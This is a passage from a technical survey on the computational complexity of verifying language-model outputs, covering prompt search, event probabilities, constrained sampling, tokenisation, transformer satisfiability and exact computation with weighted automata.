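All the difficulty then lies in choosing the prompt. Deciding whether some prompt leads to a bad output is NP-complete. It is in NP because a single run of the model can check a proposed prompt. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that the problem is hard even if the aim is one particular answer to one particular query. Their proof turns a Boolean formula into a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with a single attention layer. The vocabulary has a token for each variable and each clause, and the prompt repeats the tokens of the variables set to true. The attention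 layer averages over the text so far, which gives the frequency of each variable's token. The model moves on from one clause's token to the next only if the clause is satisfied, so it writes out the complete list of clauses only if the prompt encodes a satisfying assignment.

The problem is also NP-complete if the model samples its replies and the prompt has to give the target answer a probability of at least 1/2. The difficulty doesn't rise to NPᴾᴾ because the probability of one given answer can be computed quickly, without summing over many replies. Yu and colleagues add that their optimisation results apply to finding the best possible prompt, not to practical search methods that stop at a locally good one.

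You can verify a model's greedy output and still know little about what the model will output when it samples. If each token in a 200-token greedy output has probability 0.9, the chance of sampling that exact output is only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) examined a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing processes and has 100 per cent accuracy on its test set. They still found that sampling can produce outputs that violate the planning constraints, a problem that greedy decoding hides.

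The table lists each question, its complexity class, and its answer for the example formula. In the example, the bad output is an early stop, the threshold is 1/2, prompts set the values of x₁ and x₂, and greedy decoding chooses 0 when 0 and 1 are equally likely.

| Question | Class | Answer for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the greedy output for this prompt bad? | P | No, after an empty prompt it begins with 000 |
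| Does some prompt make the greedy output bad? | NP-complete | Yes, 01 |
| Can a bad output occur? | NP-complete | Yes, 010 for instance |
| Is it certain that none occurs? | coNP-complete | No |
| What is the most probable output? | NP-hard | 010, 011, 101 and 111 tie at 1/8 |
| Is P(E) above the threshold? | PP-complete | No, it is exactly 1/2 |
| What is P(E)? | #P-hard | 4/8 |
| Is P(E) above the threshold for a random prompt? | PP-complete | No, the average is 1/2 |
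| Is P(E) above the threshold for some prompt? | NPᴾᴾ-complete | Yes, 01 |
| Is P(E) within the threshold for every prompt? | coNPᴾᴾ-complete | No, 01 exceeds it |
| Can a user who reacts to each reply push P(E) above the threshold? | PSPACE-complete | Yes, by setting x₁ and x₃ to 1 |

### Text that has to meet a condition

Event probabilities also come up in sampling under a constraint, as with the line of exactly twelve syllables. The correct probability of the next token a is then

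P(a | prefix, E) = P(a | prefix) · P(E | prefix, a) / P(E | prefix).

The forward pass gives the factor P(a | prefix). Each of the other two factors is an event probability, which is the total probability of all continuations that have the property.

If the condition is a fixed beginning, these factors are trivial, and the program starts from that beginning. A fixed ending is harder because whether a token is a good choice depends on how likely the required ending is to follow later. Infilling, where the model has to write the missing middle of a text, combines the easy condition on the beginning with the hard one on the ending. Pachet and Roy show that the sums are #P-hard for infilling and for an exact number of syllables, since both include the length problem as a special case. Infilling becomes the length problem when the given beginning is empty and the given ending is just the end-of-sequence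 token at a fixed position, and the syllable problem does when every token counts as one syllable.

This result applies to programs that write from left to right and correct each next-token probability. Rejection sampling is also exact. It draws complete outputs until one has the property, which requires no event probabilities but takes 1/P(E) attempts on average. Practical infilling systems mostly avoid the problem by using a separate model trained for the task, whose probabilities need not match the original model's conditional probabilities.

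A common shortcut is to block any token that would make the property impossible. This guarantees the property but distorts the probabilities, as Botta and colleagues show with a model that writes fair bits and must include at least one 0. With three bits, seven outputs qualify, and each should have probability 1/7. Blocking has no effect until the model has written 11, when it forces a 0, so 110 gets probability 1/4 and the other six outputs get 1/8 each. Blocking only requires deciding whether the property is still possible, which is an NP question, but sampling correctly requires computing how probable it is.

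With real text the distortion can be much larger. Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria". Correct conditioning would make the model less likely to begin a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something, whereas blocking the word lets the model begin that sentence and then forces it to use a different word.

Kim and colleagues also measured the effect of requiring a word. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, includes "amazing" in about 0.23 per cent of its 30-token texts. A simple sampler lets it write 29 tokens and, if the word has not appeared, adds it as the thirtieth. They compared this sampler with the correct conditional distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between a text's correct probability and the one the sampler gives it. The divergence was 6.06, a factor of about 430. The unconstrained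 model is off by a factor of 1/0.0023, or about 435. The sampler therefore guarantees the word but comes hardly any closer to the correct distribution, because nearly all of its texts have "amazing" added at the end. Kim and colleagues' own method trains a model to approximate the correct distribution and then rejects any text without the word. Its divergence was 0.633, a factor of about 1.9.

### Filtered models without an efficient equivalent

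Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, it is not always possible to build a new model that has the correct probabilities from the start, instead of correcting them at each step. There is then an autoregressive model whose next-token probabilities can be computed in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time test, such that no other model of this kind has the same distribution as the first model's outputs that pass the test.

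The proof uses a model that can write any formula, followed by the sign # and any assignment. The test keeps an output only if the assignment satisfies the formula. If an efficient autoregressive model had exactly the filtered distribution, one could decide whether a formula is satisfiable by multiplying the model's next-token probabilities along the prefix consisting of the formula and #. The product is positive exactly when a satisfying assignment exists. Computing it takes one forward pass per token, so this would solve satisfiability in polynomial time.

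The argument shows that the new model could not even have the right set of possible outputs. It doesn't establish how closely an efficient model could approximate the filtered probabilities, since a model that gave unsatisfiable formulas a tiny probability might still be close.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) does cover approximation, for a distribution that does not come from a filter. Each text states a large number and then its two prime factors. A program that can prepare the whole text before writing it can do this easily by picking two random primes and multiplying them. An autoregressive model has to produce the factors from the product, so anyone could use correct next-token probabilities to factor large numbers. The proof assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor the product of two large random primes more than 1 per cent of the time. Under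 this assumption, every efficient autoregressive model has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the true distribution, for texts with large enough numbers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, and it cannot exceed 1.

### One string, many tokenisations

To prove that the total probability of a string over all its tokenisations is #P-hard, Geh and colleagues use a string that consists of "abc" repeated once for each variable, followed by one "d" for each clause. The vocabulary is "a", "bc", "ab", "c" and "d". Each "abc" can be either "a" + "bc", which stands for true, or "ab" + "c", which stands for false. The example formula has three variables and two clauses, so its string is "abcabcabcdd", and the assignment 101 corresponds to

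a · bc · ab · c · a · bc · d · d.

The model gives equal probability to the two ways of splitting each "abc". It then gives the "d" for each clause a high probability if the earlier splits make the clause true and a low one if they make it false. A tokenisation is therefore likely only if it satisfies every clause, which makes finding the most likely one NP-hard.

To count the satisfying assignments, Geh and colleagues lower the probability of "d" after a false clause until all the failing tokenisations together are less than half as probable as a single satisfying one. The count is then the string's total probability divided by the probability of the splits in one tokenisation, rounded to the nearest whole number, which is 4 in the example. All the next-token probabilities in this proof lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the hardness does not depend on exact zeros, which a softmax cannot produce.

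Geh and colleagues also lengthened an English sentence word by word and searched for a more likely tokenisation than the standard one, with a limit of one hour per search. The search time grew exponentially with the length, and no search found a more likely one. Some text that the models generated did have a more likely tokenisation, mostly computer code and text in languages other than English. One English example was "tongueless", for which Gemma-2B gives the standard tokenisation 47 per cent of the probability and "tongue" + "less" 52 per cent.

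## Do the hardness proofs apply to real transformers?

The hardness proofs so far allow the model to be any program that computes next-token probabilities in polynomial time. Chatbots run on transformers, a narrower class of programs with a fixed number of layers, weights that don't change after training, and a limit on how much text they can read. With small changes, the proofs also work for transformers, but we can conclude much less from them about typical questions to a model trained on ordinary text.

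### A transformer that checks a formula

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention first gives each position a weighted average of the vectors at all positions up to that point. The softmax function produces the weights by turning scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, often with ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. After the last layer, the model computes a score called a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities.

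Two layers are enough for the model built from a formula φ, which writes m random bits and stops early if they satisfy φ.

1. The input vector at each position contains the bit at that position and a marker pᵢ for each position i, which is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere.
2. The first feed-forward network computes ReLU(bit + pᵢ − 1) for every i. The result is the bit xᵢ at position i and 0 everywhere else, so each bit now has its own coordinate.
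3. In the second layer, attention gives all positions the same score, and therefore the same weight. After a start marker and m bits, the average is (x₁, …, xₘ)/(m+1), a single vector that contains the whole assignment.
4. The second feed-forward network multiplies this vector by m+1 and has one ReLU unit for each clause. The unit computes ReLU(1 − t), where t is the number of true parts in the clause, so it gives 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
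5. Let V be the number of failed clauses. The end-of-sequence token gets the logit g(1 − 2V), for some large number g. The filler gets 0, and the tokens 0 and 1 get −g.

Before step m+1, the position markers switch the clause units off and give 0 and 1 the logit 0 and all other tokens −g.

For the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), the clause units are ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₃). The assignment 101 makes both units 0, so the model almost certainly stops. With 100, the second unit is 1, so the model almost certainly writes the filler.

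For 300 variables, each vector needs about 900 numbers, compared with 4,096 in the smallest Llama 2 model. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) uses the same combination of uniform attention and ReLU units. Both its definition of a transformer and this construction leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most real models.

### Why softmax does not spoil the count

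Pachet and Roy use probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which softmax cannot produce. The transformer above therefore has a small chance of writing a token that the original model would never write. This chance is at most e⁻ᵍ at each of the first m steps and 3e⁻ᵍ at step m+1, so the probability of an early stop is off by at most (m+3)e⁻ᵍ. The probabilities for consecutive counts are 2⁻ᵐ apart, so rounding gives the right count if the error is less than half of that. Setting g = m+2 makes the error small enough for every m.

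In the three-variable example, g is 5 and the transformer stops early with probability 0.4899 instead of 0.5. Multiplying 0.4899 by 8 gives 3.92, which rounds to the correct count of 4. With 300 variables, g is 302. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, e⁻³⁰² rounds to zero, so the computer would produce exact zeros after all.

Geh and colleagues' proof about tokenisations needs no exact zeros. They assume that language models can express every possible autoregressive distribution, which no class of polynomial-time models can do. But the proof needs only the models built from formulas, and clause units like the ones above can compute those.

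The construction also fits what researchers have proved about the limits of transformers. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), a survey, reports that constant-depth circuits with threshold gates can simulate transformers with average-hard attention, which averages over the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest. Checking a list of clauses needs only a layer of "or" gates followed by an "and", which is well within this limit. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) cautions that results about average-hard attention don't automatically hold for softmax, whose weights are never zero. Uniform attention avoids this problem because it needs no zero weights.

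### One model, many prompts

In this construction the formula is part of the weights, so each formula needs a different model. A prompt can also contain the formula, which matters to a company that wants to verify one finished model, because the weights are fixed but the prompts vary.

If the test can refer to the prompt, the proof works even for a very simple model. Suppose the model answers every formula with m random bits, and an output passes if the bits satisfy the formula. The number of satisfying assignments can again be calculated from the probability of passing. This still works if softmax gives each bit probability 0.495 instead of 0.5, because the probability of passing is then the count times 0.495ᵐ. Tests that refer to the prompt are common, for example when a coding assistant has to write a program that passes the user's own checks.

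With a simpler test, such as "the last word is yes", the model has to check the formula itself. It can write m bits, copy out the formula clause by clause, look up the bits to mark each clause true or false, and end with "yes" if all the clauses are true. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) constructs attention heads that do this kind of lookup, though with hard attention. For softmax, *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation if they have relative position encodings, which represent the distance between tokens. The hardness proof also needs the number of steps to be polynomial. Turing-completeness alone doesn't guarantee this, but copying the formula takes only about as many tokens as the formula has.

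A fixed model cannot increase g as the formulas grow, so it always assigns a little probability to wrong tokens. But chatbot software often discards the least probable tokens before sampling, which sets their probabilities to exactly zero.

For some fixed transformers, a simple test stays easy however long the prompt is. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) studies models with no position encodings and with unique-hard attention, in which each position attends to exactly one other position. It proves that these models are equivalent to a restricted type of deterministic automaton, a machine with finitely many states and one path for each text. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) similarly shows that a small fragment of first-order logic can simulate softmax models that use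 a fixed number of bits per number. Once an automaton has read the prompt, everything that follows depends only on its current state, so a table with one entry per state gives the probability of a final "yes" in time proportional to L.

The table can be too large to use. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that the smallest equivalent automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is already about 10³⁰⁸ when n = 10. So although the running time for these models grows only linearly with the length of the text, the constant factor can be too large for any computer.

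### Limited context

A real model can also read only a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible prompts and outputs. Hardness theorems cannot rule out a fast method for a finite problem like this.

But nobody knows such a method, and enumeration still takes time exponential in L. Large formulas also fit easily into the context of current models. One with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses of three parts each has only 3,600 parts.

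Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied a related question, whether a transformer accepts at least one text, with and without a limit of n tokens on the text's length. Without the limit, no algorithm can answer this for all the transformers they consider. With it, the question is NP-complete if running time is measured as a function of n itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured as a function of the number of digits in n. (NEXPTIME is like NP, but certificates and checking times can be exponentially long.)

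### Random instances

A worst-case theorem can hold even if only a few contrived formulas are hard. Cryptography provides problems that appear to be hard even when chosen at random. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program G that stretches a random k-bit seed into a longer string, say of 2k bits. It is secure if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its outputs from truly random strings noticeably better than by guessing.

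For a given string y of 2k bits, a model writes a random k-bit seed s and stops early if the generator G maps s to y. The probability of an early stop is the number of seeds that G maps to y, divided by 2ᵏ. This is at least 2⁻ᵏ if y came from G. If y is random, it is almost certainly zero, because at most 2ᵏ of the 2²ᵏ strings are outputs of G. For k = 128, a random y is an output with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

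Suppose a coin flip decides whether y comes from the generator G or is truly random. An algorithm that computed the event probability correctly for 51 per cent of these strings could tell the two cases apart better than chance. If G is secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this.

The two-layer transformer can handle this case too. To write "G(s) = y" as a list of clauses, one adds a variable for each intermediate result in the computation of G. The seed determines all these results, so the number of satisfying assignments equals the number of matching seeds.

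The argument assumes that secure generators exist, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026), a paper on the computational side of language generation, uses the same kind of argument. It turns an algorithm that succeeds at the task it studies into one that distinguishes pseudorandom functions from truly random ones.

Ordinary arithmetic gives a less artificial example. Let N be the product of two different random 500-digit primes, and suppose a model is prompted to write a random 500-digit number, divide N by it, and answer "yes" if there is no remainder. The model can easily write out the long division, and it answers "yes" with probability 2/(9 × 10⁴⁹⁹), because the two primes are the only 500-digit numbers that divide N. A verifier who could compute event probabilities could factor N by building up a prime digit by digit, each time choosing a digit after which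 "yes" still has a positive probability. With at most ten candidates for each digit, this takes at most 5,000 computations. Computing these probabilities for typical N is therefore at least as hard as factoring typical N, which cryptographers commonly assume to be intractable.

### Whether a transformer accepts any text

Several papers study whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts at least one text, a question that doesn't involve probabilities. Some papers call this satisfiability, and others ask the reverse, whether the set of accepted texts is empty. For a model that screens prompts, the question is whether any prompt gets through. How hard it is to answer depends on the type of attention, the precision of the numbers and the length of the text.

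| Source | Attention | Precision | Text length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange | Average-hard | Unlimited, or about log n bits for n tokens | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange | Average-hard | Unlimited | At most n tokens | NP-complete |
| Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange | Softmax or average-hard, periodic position encodings | Fixed | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
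| Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange | Softmax or average-hard, any position encodings | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues | Softmax, two layers, no position encodings | Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | Unique-hard, latest of the tied positions | Fixed is enough | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | Unique-hard, earliest of the tied positions | Fixed or unlimited | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |

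Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove undecidability with a puzzle about tiles whose neighbours have to match. The transformer reads a text that lists the tiles of a triangle row by row, uses attention to look up each tile's neighbours, and accepts only if they all match. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether some triangle works, so none can decide whether such a transformer accepts any text. The proof needs hard attention, and they leave the question open for softmax.

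Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues used polynomial equations to show that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer, whether it accepts at least one text. Suppose a text of n tokens contains the letter a x times and the letter b y times. Uniform attention gives every position the fraction of tokens that are a, which is x/n. The feed-forward network keeps this fraction at the positions of b and replaces it with 0 everywhere else. Averaging over all n positions in a second layer then gives xy/n², so two layers can multiply counts. This lets a transformer accept exactly those texts whose counts solve an equation such as x² − 2y² = 1. A text with three a's and two b's passes, since 9 − 8 = 1. Such a transformer accepts at least one text only if its equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide that for every polynomial equation. The construction needs no information about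 the order of the tokens, and its numbers need only about log n bits.

Bergsträßer and colleagues get very long texts out of a small transformer by including a running counter in each text. Each block consists of a binary number and a tile. The transformer checks the counter by comparing each block with the one before it. It also looks up the latest earlier block with the same number, which contains the tile in the same column of the previous row. With N-bit numbers, the rows are 2ᴺ tiles wide, which is enough to simulate a computer with exponential memory. This makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a program can solve with exponential memory. Some problems in EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the problem's hardness doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

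The EXPSPACE result matters little for verifying real outputs, though, because it 
depends on texts far longer than any real output. For a transformer of size polynomial in n, the shortest text it accepts can have at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ tokens. With a reasonable length limit, the question is only in NP. It is also unclear whether the EXPSPACE result holds for softmax at fixed precision. Yang and colleagues note that these softmax transformers recognise the same sets of texts as unique-hard ones that pick the earliest tied position, for which the problem is in NEXPTIME, but converting one type into the other might make the transformer much larger.

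A different architecture is unlikely to make the problem easier. State-space models replace attention with a running memory of the text so far, and *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) finds complexity results for them similar to those for transformers.

### Distributions that no small model can produce

All of these results concern how hard it is to analyse a given model. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) instead examines whether any autoregressive model of reasonable size can produce a given probability distribution. It proves that for some distributions none can, even though a program can easily compute a score for each complete text.

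Like the example from Kim and colleagues, this example pairs formulas with satisfying assignments. Its conclusion is stronger because it also covers models whose number of parameters grows polynomially with the length of the text, however much data and computation went into training them. The proof assumes that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The limit doesn't apply to models with exponentially many parameters, because they can store all the answers in a lookup table.

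The two kinds of result are closely connected. For an autoregressive model, the total probability of all texts with a given prefix is easy to compute. Autoregressive models can't represent Lin and colleagues' distributions because even these prefix sums are hard to compute. Verification concerns models whose prefix sums are easy to compute but whose other sums, such as the probability of a "yes" at the end, may be hard.

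In the distribution of numbers and their factors from *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, the model itself would have to factor, whereas in the division example above, the model only divides and the verifier has to factor.

The main theorem of *Provable Long-Range Benefits* shows that minimising next-token loss can produce a recurrent network whose next k tokens look the same as the training text to every test of limited size. One such test is to multiply the factors and compare the result with the original number, so the network would have to factor numbers to pass. This doesn't contradict the paper's own factoring example, because only the size of the network is polynomial in k. The bound on its running time is exponential in k², so the network may have enough time to factor.

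Lin and colleagues also describe models that avoid the limit by generating hidden text along with the visible text. Sampling from them is still fast, but the probability of a visible text is a sum over all the hidden texts that could accompany it. A chatbot that reasons privately before answering works the same way, so even the probability of one particular answer is an event probability and can be #P-hard to compute.

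### What remains open for trained models

Although satisfiability is NP-hard, engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to check chip designs. The solvers handle many industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, but fail on some specially constructed formulas with a few hundred. Industrial formulas have structure that the solvers can exploit, which the worst-case theorem does not account for. Trained language models might have exploitable structure too. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that tools for verifying feed-forward networks have improved substantially over the past decade, but that verifying transformers is still largely out of reach.

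Some evidence suggests that transformers learn only part of what they can express. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues cite several experiments in which transformers easily learned to tell which of two letters is more common, but not whether the number of a's is even. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested patterns that finite automata can recognise. If a pattern could be expressed in C-RASP, a simple counting language, trained transformers still recognised it in texts much longer than those in training. Otherwise, their accuracy collapsed beyond the training length.

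C-RASP is only a partial guide to what transformers can learn. It can compare counts only through linear inequalities, but Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also successfully trained transformers on patterns such as "the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's". Tests on short texts are also inconclusive. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP programs and transformers in general, no algorithm can compute a training length that guarantees correct behaviour on all longer texts. With fixed precision, such a length exists, but the known bound is exponential.

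Even if training never produces weights like those in the proofs, a capable model can still carry out the hard computations. A chatbot that reliably follows instructions will do the division task when asked, and a verifier who has to cover every prompt must cover that one. The sums may still be easy to compute for typical prompts and properties. The hardness theorems don't address this, so the evidence has to come from experiments, such as Wadhwa and colleagues' measurements of how much work the search took.

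The sum over tokenisations that Geh and colleagues studied is #P-hard but easy in practice, because one term, the standard tokenisation, nearly always dominates it. A likely reason is that models are trained mostly on standard tokenisations. A leaked address has no standard context and can appear in many different replies, so a single term is unlikely to dominate the sum over those replies.

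## Which models and properties allow an exact answer in polynomial time?

Computing the exact probability of an event takes polynomial time if a small amount of memory is enough to track both the model and the property as the output grows, and if the calculation counts each output exactly once. Finite-state models can meet both conditions. Transformers usually don't meet the first, but a few simple questions about them can still be answered exactly in polynomial time.

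### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton has a finite set of states and a matrix A(x) for each token x. The entry in row q and column r is the weight of writing x while moving from state q to state r. A row vector λ lists the initial weight of each state, and a column vector μ lists the final weights. The weight of an output is

λ · A(x₁) · A(x₂) · … · A(xₙ) · μ.

This product sums the weights of every path through the states that produces the output. A path's weight comes from multiplying the weights along it.

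In a probabilistic automaton, no weight is negative, the initial weights add up to 1, and at every state the final weight and all outgoing transition weights together add up to 1. The final weight is the probability of stopping at that state, so it corresponds to the probability of a language model's end-of-sequence token.

N-gram models and hidden Markov models (HMMs) are special cases. In an n-gram model, the next token depends only on the previous n−1 tokens, so each state is a list of n−1 tokens, and each output corresponds to one path through the states. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a model that looks back two tokens has 2.5 billion states. An HMM moves at random between hidden states, which might correspond roughly to parts of speech. The probabilities for each token depend only on the current hidden state, and many paths can usually produce the same output.

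The examples below use a small Markov chain, which is an n-gram model with n = 2. It writes the symbols a and b with these probabilities:

| Previous symbol | Next is a | Next is b |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.8 |

### The forward algorithm

Let T be the sum of the matrices A(x) over all tokens x. The total weight of all outputs of length n is then

Σ λ · A(x₁) · … · A(xₙ) · μ = λ · Tⁿ · μ.

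The two sides are equal because multiplying out Tⁿ gives one term for each output. For 50,000 tokens and a length of 20, the left side has about 10⁹⁴ terms, but the right side takes only 20 vector-matrix multiplications. Doing these multiplications from left to right is called the forward algorithm.

To include only the outputs with a given property, we can run the model alongside a deterministic automaton that tests for the property. This second automaton has states of its own, and each token moves it from its current state s to exactly one next state, δ(s, x). The combined machine, called the product, has a state for each pair (q, s). If αₜ(q, s) is the total probability of all prefixes of t tokens that lead to this pair, then

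αₜ₊₁(r, s′) = Σ αₜ(q, s) · A(x)[q, r], summed over all q, s and x with δ(s, x) = s′.

After n steps, the event probability is the sum of αₙ over the pairs in which the second automaton accepts.

Suppose the property is "the output has an even number of b's" and the length is 3. The second automaton needs two states, even and odd, so the table has four columns:

| Symbols written | a, even | a, odd | b, even | b, odd |
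|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.485 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.365 |

For instance, the entry 0.485 is 0.45 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2. The answer is 0.485 + 0.05 = 0.535. The four outputs with the property, aaa, abb, bab and bba, have probabilities 0.405, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.08, which also add up to 0.535.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a running time of O(nmh²) for n tokens, an HMM with h hidden states and a property automaton with m edges. With h = 1,000 and m = n = 100, that is about 10¹⁰ operations, which take seconds. This is fast enough that some researchers train an HMM to imitate a transformer and use it to steer the transformer's output, as in *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026).

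Many useful properties have small deterministic automata. A search for a fixed string of k characters needs k+1 states, one for each possible length of the match so far. A search for all 3,294 Enron addresses in Wadhwa and colleagues' privacy test needs at most one state for each character in the list, plus one, which is about 80,000 if the addresses average 25 characters. The leak probability is therefore hard to compute because of the transformer rather than the test.

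Other properties are simple to describe but need huge automata. A deterministic automaton that checks whether an output contains each of n given tokens exactly once needs a different state for each subset of those tokens that may have already appeared, which takes 2ⁿ states. Even when the tokens are independent, the probability of this property equals a permanent, which is #P-hard to compute.

### Outputs of any length

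For automata, the sum over outputs of every length is also easy to compute. The matrix S = I + T + T² + … satisfies S = I + T · S, so if the series converges, S is the inverse of I − T, and the total weight of all outputs is

λ · (I − T)⁻¹ · μ.

Inverting a matrix takes time cubic in the number of states. Agarwal and Thakkar (2026), in *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata*, show that it is enough to invert a separate block for each group of states that can all reach one another, which is faster when the groups are small. They also prove that if no weight is negative and every state lies on some complete path, the total is finite exactly when the spectral radius of T is below 1. (The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue and gives the rate at which Tⁿ grows.)

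Suppose the example chain stops with probability 0.1 after each symbol and otherwise continues as before. To find the probability of an even number of b's, we could invert a matrix for the four pairs, but negative weights offer a shortcut. If every b is given an extra factor of −1, the weights of all outputs add up to P(even) − P(odd). Let u and v be the totals for everything that can follow an a and a b. Then

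u = 0.1 + 0.81u − 0.09v
v = 0.1 + 0.18u − 0.72v.

The solution is u ≈ 0.475 and v ≈ 0.108. The difference P(even) − P(odd) is therefore 0.5u − 0.5v = 9/49, and P(even) is 29/49, or about 0.592.

The same formula shows whether an automaton is certain to stop. In Cotterell and colleagues' coin example, only the state for tails can stop, so the finite outputs have total probability 1/2 · 1/(1 − 1/2) · 1/2 = 1/2. A probabilistic automaton stops with probability 1 exactly when it can still eventually stop from every state it can reach. Automata therefore avoid the halting problem that arises for general autoregressive models.

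Agarwal and Thakkar also prove that, once useless states are removed, any weighted automaton with non-negative weights and a finite total weight can be turned into a probabilistic automaton with the same states. If d(q) is the total weight of everything that can follow state q, the new weight of a move from q to r is the old weight times d(r)/d(q). These factors cancel along any path except at the ends, so the probability of each output is its original weight divided by the total.

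Applying this to the product of a model and a property gives a new model that generates only outputs with the property, in the correct conditional proportions. If the property is having length 3 and an even number of b's, the new model's first letter is a with probability 0.445/0.535, or about 0.83, instead of 0.5. Kim and colleagues proved that filtered autoregressive models don't always have an efficient equivalent of this kind, but automata filtered by a small deterministic automaton always do.

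### When one output has several paths

In a nondeterministic automaton, a token can lead to several next states, and the automaton accepts an output if at least one path ends in an accepting state. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) states that a regular expression (the pattern notation of many search tools) with k symbols converts into a nondeterministic automaton with k+1 states, while an equivalent deterministic automaton can need exponentially many.

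The forward algorithm also runs on a nondeterministic automaton, but it adds up paths, so an output with two accepting paths counts twice. Sun and Meel's example is the property that "Alice" and "Bob" occur two positions apart. The text "Alice Bob Bob Alice" has two accepting paths, one for the words in positions 1 and 3 and one for those in positions 2 and 4. If each of four words is equally likely to be "Alice", "Bob" or something else, there are 81 possible texts. The automaton has 36 accepting paths, but only 32 texts have the property, because four of them have two paths. The forward algorithm would return 36/81 = 0.444 instead of the correct 32/81 = 0.395.

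An output can have many paths in the *model* without causing this error. The probabilities of its paths in an HMM add up to its total probability, but each extra path in the property automaton adds that total again.

Rivaud and Pachet (2018), in *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints*, prove that no simple correction works in general. They start from a formula with n variables and two literals in each clause. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is easy, but counting its satisfying assignments is #P-complete. They build an automaton that reads an assignment as a string of n bits. At the first bit it branches into one chain of n states for each clause, and a chain accepts if the bits make its clause false. For K clauses this takes only Kn + 1 states. The automaton accepts exactly the assignments that do not satisfy the formula, so if the model writes fair bits, the probability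 of acceptance gives the count.

The formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) is of this type. The first chain accepts 000 and 001, and the second accepts 100 and 110, so the other four assignments satisfy the formula. Adding the clause (x₂ or x₃) creates a third chain, which accepts 000 and 100. This gives six accepting paths but still four accepted strings, because 000 and 100 each violate two clauses.

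The forward algorithm gives the correct answer if the automaton is unambiguous, meaning that it has exactly one accepting path for each text it accepts, even if it is nondeterministic. For example, suppose the property is that the twentieth token from the end is b, in a text of unknown length. A deterministic automaton has to track which of the last 20 tokens were b, which takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million. A nondeterministic automaton needs only 21 states. It stays in its first state, leaves it at any one b, and then counts 19 more tokens. Only one choice of b can be right, so each accepted text has exactly one accepting path, and the forward algorithm gives the correct answer with 21 states.

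An exact answer also takes polynomial time when each output has at most a fixed number of accepting paths. Amarilli, Monet and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words*, study the simplest kind of model, in which each position has its own probabilities and all positions are independent. For automata with at most k accepting paths per output, they give an exact algorithm that takes time O(s⁴ᵏn), where s is the size of the automaton. When k = 2, it runs the forward algorithm once as usual and once on an automaton that follows two different paths at the same time. In the Alice and Bob example, the first run counts 36 paths. The second counts 8 ordered pairs of different paths, two for each text that was counted twice, so the correct number of texts is 36 − 8/2 = 32.

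Without a limit on the number of paths, even a single search pattern can be hard if it contains wildcards, written "?", which match any character. Amarilli and colleagues prove this with a pattern that can fit a partly random text in several places. Take the condition (x₁ and x₂) or (x₂ and x₃). The text and the pattern are

text: $111$x₁x₂x₃$111$
pattern: $11?$?11$

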